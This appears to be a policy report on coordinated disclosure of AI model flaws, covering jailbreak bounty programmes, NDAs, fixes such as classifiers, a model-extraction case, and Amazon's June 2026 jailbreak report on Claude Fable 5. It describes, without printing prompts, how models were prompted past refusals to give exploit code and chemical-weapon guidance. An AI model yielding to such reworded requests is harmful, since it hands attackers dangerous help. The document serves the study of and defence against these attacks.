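Governments may also know things that vendors don't. Intelligence agencies can see which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they could tell vendors which repair is most urgent. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks government has an important role in telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it. He expects finders to use Gold Eagle for flaws that need national coordination and to contact the vendor first about other flaws.

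This argument is somewhat weaker for cloud flaws, because neither the government nor customers can install the repair. Until the provider has finished, officials can move their own sensitive data elsewhere and ask whether other providers have the same flaw. Once an attack has begun, they can also look for the same attacker in other networks and try to trace whatever was stolen.

Critics counter that a collection of unfixed flaws is an obvious target. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could "hit one bug jackpot". Recent breaches support this concern. In November 2026 intruders got into systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, and the CIA and FBI also suffered breaches. None of these is known to have involved Gold Eagle,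 which is housed in the Treasury but receives its reports through a separate system.

The power to delay onward distribution matters because each additional agency that receives a report could leak it. A CRA notice can reach ENISA and 27 national CSIRTs. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it, the figure used earlier for illustration, the chance of at least one leak among the 28 is about 43%.

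The other objection is that a state may use the flaw itself. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, explains that the NSA can either tell the vendor about a flaw and make everyone safer, or keep it secret and use it to attack other networks. The agency had said that it disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities it found, but Schneier notes that outsiders did not know whether the other 9% meant one flaw or a thousand. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* found that White House policy favoured disclosure but had important loopholes. The NSA had kept flaws in Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet network equipment secret, probably without breaking the letter of the policy. The flaws became public in 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's tools.

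The NSA had not received those flaws through a disclosure programme, so the episode doesn't prove that governments misuse companies' reports. But it suggests that they are tempted to, and that even an intelligence agency can lose the flaws it keeps. The June order gives the NSA a say in forming the clearinghouse, and section 2(d) does not ban using reported flaws for attack. An explicit ban would not hinder defenders and might persuade more companies to take part.

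China is also suspected of using reported flaws in attacks. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for 2022 linked a rise in Chinese hackers' use of previously unknown flaws to the first year of the two-day rule. The timing fits, but Microsoft could not trace particular attacks to particular reports. In 2023, dozens of security experts warned the EU in an open letter that its 24-hour rule could also let governments use unfixed flaws for intelligence or surveillance. They wanted the law to forbid this and to start the deadline only once a fix or workaround existed. The final Act kept the 24-hour deadline.

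The objections are weaker against the EU's rule than against China's. The CRA requires vendors to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so secrecy protects users less and a warning may help other victims. The Act also requires little technical detail at first. The 24-hour warning mainly establishes that the problem exists and where the product is sold, and the 72-hour notice describes only the general nature of the flaw and the attack. Neither has to include working attack code. China's rule, by contrast, requires technical information about flaws that perhaps nobody else has found.

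Gold Eagle is voluntary, so companies can decide case by case. A provider has little reason to submit details of an unexploited flaw that affects only its own tuning platform before repairing it, because it can protect all its customers itself. It has more reason to tell a coordinator early if the same flaw is likely to exist on several clouds. Luta Security notes that fewer than a hundred of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs Anthropic had reported to other organisations had been patched. Telling a government about the rest sooner would do little unless it also helped someone repair them.

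## Fixing a model flaw, keeping it confidential and publishing it

European and American law rarely sets a deadline for a model flaw that nobody has exploited, so the finder and the vendor mostly decide between themselves how to fix it, how long to keep it confidential and how much to publish. These decisions depend on one another, because a filter that takes a week to build justifies a shorter embargo than retraining that takes months.

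### How far each fix reaches

A developer can respond to a model flaw in roughly six ways. The times below are rough estimates.

| Fix | Time to deploy | Cost to legitimate users | Hosts | Tuned copies | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Days to weeks | Some harmless requests fail | Each must add it | Protected if the host puts it in front of them | Protected only if whoever runs them adds it |
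| Retraining | Weeks to months | The model may refuse more or behave differently | Protected once they switch to the new weights | Customers usually have to tune again | Old copies stay as they were |
| Changed interface | Days, or longer if customers need notice | Software that used the old option may stop working | Each must change its own interface | Protected if they use the same interface | No effect |
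| Tighter permissions | Days, if a system for approving users exists | Applications, delays and less privacy | Each must enforce them | Protected if the host enforces them | No effect |
| New guidance | Hours to days | Customers do the work | Helps those who follow it | Same | Same |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Customers lose the model | Each must switch it off | Stop only if the host closes them too | No effect |

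A developer can add a classifier without changing the model. The one Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 took less than three weeks, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A new classifier that stops 99 of those attacks but also blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests would block about 5,000 harmless requests a day, or about 50 for every attack it stops.

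Anthropic accepts some of these errors deliberately. It sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker with a minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within that margin. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model so that the user still gets an answer.

Retraining changes the model itself, so the improvement reaches every host that installs the new weights. But the developer has to test the whole model again, because training it to refuse one kind of request can change its answers to others. Retraining may also disrupt applications that customers have built around the old model's behaviour.

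Tighter permissions let a developer keep a risky capability available to people with a good reason to use it. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, participants in the company's approval programme for cybersecurity work generally have to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse, and they must apply separately for external use. A large security firm can handle this paperwork more easily than a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

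New guidance works only when the reader is the potential victim. For example, a customer can follow advice to disconnect an assistant from private files until the developer has dealt with a prompt injection. Such advice doesn't help against a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker.

Withdrawing a hosted model is the fastest way to stop its misuse, but it also cuts off everyone else who uses it. When US restrictions in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for all users. It restored access through its own services on 1 July, but could only promise to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. Cloud providers' customers may therefore wait longer than the developer's own customers to regain access once a problem is resolved.

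### An interface changed after a private report

One early case of an interface change involved a flaw made public in March 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders with only ordinary paid access could copy one layer of some hosted language models and learn how wide the models were. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, both companies whose products had the flaw.

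The researchers had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services, according to their blog post of the same title (2024). They built a demonstration in November and in December privately notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variation worked there. It is unclear whether the recipients included Microsoft, which sold access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud.

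Google changed its interface after the customary 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted requests that combined the option to make chosen words more or less likely with the option to show the model's probabilities. The paper came out later that month, about three months after the flaw was reported.

The change made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack cost about ten times as much with one option as with both. They had estimated that copying the layer would cost $2,000 for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and $8,000 for another, so a competitor could still afford ten times as much. But one layer is a small part of a model, and they saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to copy the rest.

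Stronger fixes would have had greater drawbacks for customers. Removing the option to adjust word probabilities would have prevented the attack, but customers used it for legitimate purposes, such as keeping answers within set constraints. Adding random noise to the probabilities could have made them less useful. An effective cap on requests would have required the provider to pool all its users' records, which raises privacy problems. Anthropic had never offered the option to adjust word probabilities, so it had nothing to fix.

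The finders attacked only OpenAI models for which they had permission in advance, checked their results with OpenAI and deleted the data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured the width without copying the layer and withheld the number at OpenAI's request. They published the widths of older models that OpenAI had since retired.

Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time. Research on copying models through their interfaces has continued. *Can't Hide Behind the API*, published in June 2024, concerns commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Restricting two options on a chat service does not protect a different product, so providers have to check each interface separately.

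### Whether 90 days suits a model flaw

The 90-day custom developed around flaws that a vendor can fix permanently. It suited the interface case fairly well, although restricting two options seems like less than three months of engineering work. The companies may have needed time to see which customers would be affected, or they may have worked to the deadline.

A classifier can be ready much sooner. If it blocks a jailbreak on day 10 and keeps working, keeping the jailbreak confidential for the other 80 days does little for users. If slight variations still get through, the technique needs to stay confidential for longer. The developer should therefore test variations as well as the reported prompt before agreeing to publication.

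Other people may find the same jailbreak during a long embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of the four leading models tested. These jailbreaks combined simple, already public techniques. A 90-day embargo on one such combination offers little protection, but a jailbreak that took specialists months to develop may stay secret much longer.

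Some flaws have no lasting fix. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A deadline can push a slow developer to act, but it can't produce a fix that nobody knows how to make. If a finder publishes a dangerous technique in full on day 90, attackers can use it at once and customers have no fix to install. But if everyone waits for a perfect fix before disclosing the flaw, the public may never hear of it.

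Flaws that affect several developers' models complicate the deadline further. Suppose a finder reports a jailbreak to one developer on day 0 and learns on day 60 that it also works on another company's model. With a single 90-day deadline, the second developer gets only 30 days. If it gets its own 90 days, the first has to wait until day 150 for publication. The finder can avoid much of this problem by testing several models before sending the first report.

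A better arrangement would disclose the existence of a flaw before the technique for exploiting it. After about 30 days, or sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, the finder and the developers could announce the affected models, the type of harm and the protection in place. They could describe the technique once every affected service has a tested mitigation, and permanently withhold prompts or answers that would remain dangerous. Developers would still face a deadline, but missing it would not give attackers a working method.

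Anthropic sets deadlines of 30 or 45 days for flaws in other organisations' software, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* also allows publication once a patch is out. Its programme for biological jailbreaks sets no date after which a finder may publish. Part of the difference is reasonable, because software users need details to protect themselves and few people need a working biological jailbreak. But this doesn't justify indefinitely concealing the fact that a jailbreak existed.

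### Where finders can report a jailbreak

The rules for reporting jailbreaks vary by company and by type of harm. The strictest programmes require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the finder to reveal specified information. The entries for Google, Meta and xAI, and the detailed terms of Anthropic's cyber programme, are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account.

| Channel | Who may submit | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other developers? |
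|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with consent, even after a fix | Only with consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | The NDA covers all findings | No clear exception |
| Google | Users, through feedback in the product | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | Same |
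| Meta | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | Same | Same |
| xAI | Anyone, by email | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | Same |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information. Participants get free access to a test version with the same classifiers as the latest model, and a confidential set of harmful questions that their jailbreak must get the model to answer. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but very little else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme as also covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its published scope mentions only biological threats.

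Anthropic's cyber programme is almost the reverse. It is open to everyone and requires no NDA, but it pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because the US restrictions on Fable 5 pressured the company to show that it handled cyber reports well. That is plausible, but cyber and biological research also differ. Defenders can use research on cyberattacks to repair software, whereas instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. This justifies hiding the instructions in both programmes, but does not explain why only finders in the cyber programme may warn other developers.

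OpenAI (2026) made its biological programme permanent in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants still have to sign an NDA. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), published in April, required an NDA covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Most other jailbreaks fall outside OpenAI's reward programmes. When the company launched its first bounty in 2023, it argued that model safety problems were not "individual, discrete bugs", as TechTarget reported. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public programme for safety problems, such as attacks that take over a user's AI agent. The programme still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy.

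That programme accepts a report of agent hijacking only if the attack works at least half the time. This keeps out weak reports but makes cases near the threshold hard to judge. If a finder succeeds in 22 of 40 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from about 40% to 69%, so the true rate could be on either side of 50%. An attack that steals a user's email one time in five would not qualify, though a criminal who sent it to thousands of people could steal email from hundreds of them.

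Google relies on feedback buttons and a form for reporting illegal content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that they could report individual answers but could not describe a jailbreak technique or track a report. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Both sides could be right if the developer can block the class quickly but needs much longer to remove the underlying weakness.

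An open channel is also of little use if nobody reads the reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. xAI may have acted without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing cannot know whether to wait, write again or warn someone else.

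### Confidentiality agreements and other developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's most serious objection is that NDAs can stop finders from warning other companies. For example, if a finder in a biological programme discovers and reports a jailbreak that works on three developers' models, the NDA may bar the finder from telling the other two developers. The first developer can then protect its own model while attackers use the jailbreak on the others.

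Anthropic's policies differ on this point. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks finders to report separately to every affected AI company and promises never to restrict such reports. But it covers ordinary security flaws, and the biological programme forbids disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without consent. A cautious finder would have to assume that the signed agreement takes precedence.

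The developer could itself pass on the warning through the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement, but the finder cannot be sure that it will reach everyone affected.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Details of an unfixed jailbreak or of how a classifier works could help attackers. The test questions are sensitive because they indicate which biological information the developer considers dangerous. If the questions became public, participants could also prepare answers to those particular questions, and the test would no longer show whether a jailbreak was universal.

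These reasons do not justify everything the agreements cover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements go beyond preventing harm and mostly protect developers' reputations. They quote Katie Moussouris, who asks why anyone would sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organisation what is wrong with it. The rules may also keep some capable testers away, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave support this with only a handful of comments on a technology forum.

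They also suspect that developers have a legal motive for ignoring reports, because a recorded warning could help a future plaintiff prove negligence. This incentive is real, but they have no evidence that it explains any particular unanswered report, since reports would also go unanswered if staff were overworked.

The proposed NDA would keep harmful answers and complete prompts secret. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could notify governments and other affected developers immediately. Immediate notification seems the easiest exception to accept, since a competitor's security team has its own reasons to keep the technique quiet. The exception could also require recipients to observe the same embargo, since a developer might fear that a rival would use the report in its marketing.

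Until developers change their terms, a finder should test a new jailbreak on several companies' models and read each agreement before submitting anything. If an agreement has no exception for telling other developers, the finder can ask for one in writing. Telling the other developers first would avoid a confidentiality rule that starts at submission, but not one the finder accepted on joining the programme.

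### Legal protection for finders

Testing for jailbreaks can break a developer's rules, because the tester tries to make the model produce prohibited answers. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may also forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which testers often need. They want developers to promise safe harbour unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the published rules for testing.

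Anthropic makes such a promise for good-faith research under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic still invites people to report jailbreaks by email, though the policy, read literally, does not clearly protect the testing that produces those reports. The company also decides alone whether a finder acted in good faith. OpenAI's 2024 bug bounty rules were more explicit, extending safe harbour to research on model behaviour even though they offered no reward for most of it.

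The gap is wider when a finder tests a model through a cloud host. Anthropic excludes systems that other companies own or operate from its policy and tells finders to follow those companies' disclosure rules. Anyone testing Claude on another company's cloud therefore needs to check both the host's terms and Anthropic's. The host may permit research into its own software but not attempts to obtain dangerous answers from the model.

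A promise not to sue also leaves finders with some risks. It doesn't bind public prosecutors, and Anthropic's wording doesn't guarantee that a finder's account will stay open. Losing an account can end the research and prevent the finder from checking whether a fix works. Anthropic gives test accounts to participants in its biological programme, and more finders would benefit if developers also offered such accounts for other types of jailbreak.

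Finders can reduce their risk by asking permission in advance, as Carlini and colleagues did. But those researchers were well known and had a co-author at OpenAI, and a student with no contacts might get no reply. A published rule covering jailbreak testing would apply equally to both. It should include an anonymous route, which Longpre and Appel also recommend, for people whose employer or country makes reporting risky.

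### What to publish when a flaw cannot be fully fixed

An advisory for an ordinary flaw can tell customers which version to install. If developers can suppress a jailbreak but not eliminate it, the advisory has to describe the remaining risk without helping attackers.

A public advisory can safely name the affected models and versions, the general type of prohibited help the flaw makes available, and the date on which each host added protection. It should say whether fine-tuned copies have the same protection and which downloadable versions will stay vulnerable. Customers need to know whether the flaw could expose their data or only help an attacker harm others. If their data are at risk, the advisory should tell them which connected tools to switch off and which records to check.

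The advisory should also give test results before and after the mitigation. Suppose graders checked every answer and found that a technique worked in 12 of 40 conversations before the developer added a classifier and in none of 300 afterwards. The developer can report with 95% confidence that the technique now works less than 1% of the time under the conditions tested. It should not claim to have fixed the flaw, because a new variation might work more often.

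The developer should leave the prompts and the harmful answers out of the published account. How much to reveal about the technique is harder to decide, since even a short description may be enough for an expert to reconstruct the jailbreak. The developer can check the draft by giving it to a skilled tester who has not seen the original report. If the tester can reconstruct the jailbreak within a day, the draft contains too much detail.

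Admitting that a jailbreak exists helps customers and other developers more than it helps attackers. A bank can decide not to connect the model to its payment system, and another developer can ask whether its own model is affected. Some developers may object that even this admission invites people to look for the jailbreak, but the effect is probably small for leading models, because attackers already expect them to have jailbreaks.

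## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which Amazon hosts but Anthropic controls. About a day after Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with US officials, the government imposed restrictions that took the model offline worldwide. Many of the people involved spoke to journalists anonymously and contradicted one another, so parts of the story remain uncertain.

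Amazon was the finder, a host and one of Anthropic's largest investors. GeekWire reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, while Fortune (2026) reports about $8 billion invested and up to $25 billion more committed. Both add up to as much as $33 billion, so they probably differ only in how much they count as already invested. Amazon was also among the first companies to get Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for finding software flaws, through the Glasswing programme.

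### Release, report and suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners. The US government knew about the release beforehand. Officials had not objected, according to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic claims that they explicitly approved it. The Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 without finding significant concerns, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

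Amazon's researchers then found a prompting method that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. The sources also said Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all leading models, including those of other developers. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios, which does not name them or describe what they knew.

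On Friday the administration called Anthropic and told it to take both models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic's side says the call came at about 1 p.m. and that officials mentioned a national security threat without giving details. An administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

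A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### Whether Amazon told Anthropic, and whether the government had asked

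Herrera and Nolan write in Fortune that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", but give neither a date nor a source. A few days earlier, Kahn (2026), also in Fortune, had described the date of first contact as unclear. Amazon has not publicly clarified the timing. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask a large cloud provider about security risks and that Amazon does not share the details. Amazon would not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had done the testing (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

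Amazon's researchers reportedly tested Fable 5 after its release, so Anthropic can have had at most about two days' notice before Jassy spoke to Bessent. Anthropic had a report by Friday night. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had reviewed a report that "we believe is the basis of the government's directive". This wording suggests that officials had not told Anthropic which report they were relying on. Amazon most likely told Anthropic within three days of the release, but it is not established whether Amazon did so before telling the government.

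Accounts also differ on who started the conversation with the government. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report, Cai and Haslett (2026) cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering an administration request for feedback. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the finding himself. Both could be true if the "request" was the officials' suggestion that he speak to Bessent, or if the administration had asked for general impressions of the new model. Neither version shows that the government commissioned the test. Nolan (2026) considered that point unclear in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, and nobody has since clarified it on the record.

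The National Security Agency's (NSA) role is also unclear. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that NSA officials were not involved in Friday's decision. The agency may have checked the report without being asked what to do about it.

### How serious the finding was

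Administration officials thought the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, while Anthropic called it narrow. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It did not mention the code showing how to exploit one of them until 30 June, when it acknowledged that code.

By then Anthropic had retested the report's examples on other models. It says Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

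This is a developer's test of its own model, but it has some outside support. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. About 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter calling for an end to the restrictions, according to Kahn, though most had not read the report.

The retest shows that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers little that was new. It doesn't show what the same technique would have achieved on harder, unfamiliar code, where Fable 5 should have had the greatest advantage, and Anthropic's account doesn't describe a test on such code. Amazon's researchers had used only code with known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted some. A problem that eight models can all solve may be easy, and models may also have read about known vulnerabilities during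 training.

The fullest outside assessment came from Katie Moussouris of Luta Security. Anthropic had shared the report with her privately and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. According to The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2026), she said Anthropic was not paying her. The magazine attributes the report to the White House, while other accounts attribute it to Amazon.

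In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on 14 June, Moussouris argued that the model had done what defenders need every day by finding flaws, repairing them and testing the repairs. She denied that this was a jailbreak and thought that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at defence.

Her judgment that the risk was small is better supported than her claim that there was no jailbreak. By her own account, Fable 5 refused a direct request, then gave similar help when the researchers asked differently. The researchers had therefore bypassed a safeguard, even if the help they got was fairly harmless. Anthropic accepted that point when it called the behaviour a borderline case that its safeguards block out of caution.

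The administration's supporters objected more to Anthropic's attitude than to its technical argument. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and told the New York Times that Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

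Anthropic's choice of reviewer also caused trouble because, according to Axios, officials regarded Moussouris as a political opponent. Axios reports that she became involved after the suspension, but her own post suggests that she received the report before anyone expected an order.

### The new classifier and the return of the model

Anthropic's engineers spent much of the next two weeks in Washington. The company trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says answers in the remaining cases may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return to Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds later.

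The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the changes. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as not good enough and made it do more (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The testers may have thought the safeguards were strong in general but still too weak against this technique. Neither account comes directly from CAISI, and outsiders would need its results to judge which is fairer.

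Anthropic has not said how many attempts its 99% figure is based on, or whether they included variations on the technique. Even if only one of 200 attempts had got through, a block rate of 99.5%, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate would extend down to 97.2%. A classifier trained on one report may also do much worse against an attacker who changes the wording.

Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, published on 2 July, Moussouris argued that she had predicted this result. She expects the burden to fall mainly on organisations that need help with security but will never qualify for access to Mythos.

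Her criticism is stronger because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, an attacker may get much the same help from it. If Anthropic's retest is right, the new classifier removed little danger from the reported examples while inconveniencing legitimate users. The classifier makes more sense as protection against whatever the technique might have unlocked on harder targets, which the retest did not settle.

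### Comparison with the usual steps

| Step | Usual practice | What happened with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | The finder tells the vendor privately | Amazon reportedly told Anthropic promptly, on an unknown date; it told officials on 11 June |
| Validation | The vendor checks the report before others act on it | The government acted the day after Jassy's call; Anthropic published its retest on 30 June |
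| Agreed severity | Finder and vendor discuss a rating, sometimes with a coordinator | No agreement, and no common scale to settle it |
| Time to fix | Often 45 or 90 days | Suspension in about a day; new classifier within 18 days of the order |
| Notice to other hosts | The developer tells them at about the same time | No public account of when Google or Microsoft heard |
| Publication | Together, once a fix is ready | Anthropic and the press from 12 June; Moussouris in more detail on 14 June |

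Anthropic fixed the flaw quickly, though it had an unusual incentive to do so because the model earned nothing while it was offline. The suspension also protected the other hosts, Google and Microsoft, from the jailbreak, so they did not need to build filters. However, their customers had no time to prepare for losing the model.

Validation and severity assessment went worse than the other steps. Anthropic, the administration and Moussouris all examined the finding but did not agree on a result before the government acted. The severity scale Anthropic outlined on 30 June would have focused the dispute on capability gain, and Anthropic's evidence would put the jailbreak at the lowest level. Amazon might have disagreed, but its assessment is not public.

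It is less clear whether anyone should have notified other developers. GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, but according to Anthropic it did so without any bypass. Under the definition Cattell and colleagues propose, the same answer can be a flaw in Fable 5, because Anthropic had promised to block such help, and normal behaviour in a model whose developer had made no such promise.

Moussouris's post came out before the fix and described the technique in enough detail for others to try it. Publishing before a fix would ordinarily be a serious failure, but here it probably did little harm because Fable 5 was already offline and came back with the new classifier in place.

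### Whether to go to the government at once

Amazon had a reasonable case for telling the government immediately. Fable 5 was already in public use, so someone else might find the same technique while private discussions continued. The likely victims of a cyberattack were banks, hospitals and others outside Anthropic's customer base, whom the government could warn but Anthropic could not. Telling officials privately also does not make the flaw public, and it need not end the embargo.

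Amazon also could not rely on Anthropic to judge its own model strictly, and had no independent body to appeal to. If the administration had asked for feedback, Amazon would have found it hard to defend keeping quiet about a known jailbreak. It stood to lose money as an investor and as a host if the model went offline, which makes it more plausible that its researchers were, as Fortune puts it, "genuinely unnerved".

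The case would be stronger still if attackers were already using the technique. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using it, but it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. Without more evidence, this suspicion adds little to the case.

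However, coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to check a report because first impressions are often wrong. A comparison with GPT-5.5 would have shown officials on 11 June that the examples were not unique to Fable 5. Instead, they went from Jassy's call to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. The shutdown also took the model away from defenders, including Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws.

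When the government received Amazon's report, it had been in dispute with Anthropic for months over military use of Anthropic's models. A couple of weeks earlier, it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign company's access to Mythos. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the order was based on objective security concerns, according to CyberScoop. Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew of these tensions, though it is unclear whether he expected restrictions to follow.

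There was also no established procedure for the government's response to the report. The executive order of 2 June had made cooperation on new models voluntary. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Fortune that the export-control letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. If a private report can lead to an order like this overnight, developers may become less willing to tell officials about problems, and finders may hesitate to report anything that could shut down a product they depend on.

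The consequences for Anthropic have outlasted the suspension. In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, the company cites the June restrictions and warns investors that similar actions could occur again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2 October 2026). Anthropic filed its registration publicly on 26 October, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

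On balance, the objections apply more to how fast the government acted than to Amazon's decision to inform it. Telling Anthropic and the government on the same day would have been reasonable for a model with these capabilities. But CAISI would have been a better first recipient than the Treasury Secretary, and the report should have included results from other companies' models. Giving Anthropic and CAISI a few days to reproduce the finding would have left Fable 5 exposed a little longer, but officials would then have known how much the jailbreak added before deciding whether to shut the model down.

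Anthropic has since promised to notify the government itself when it identifies a significant jailbreak, and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. If it keeps these promises, a finder will have less reason to go to officials separately. But the promise to notify the government covers only jailbreaks that Anthropic considers significant, and Anthropic did not consider this one significant.
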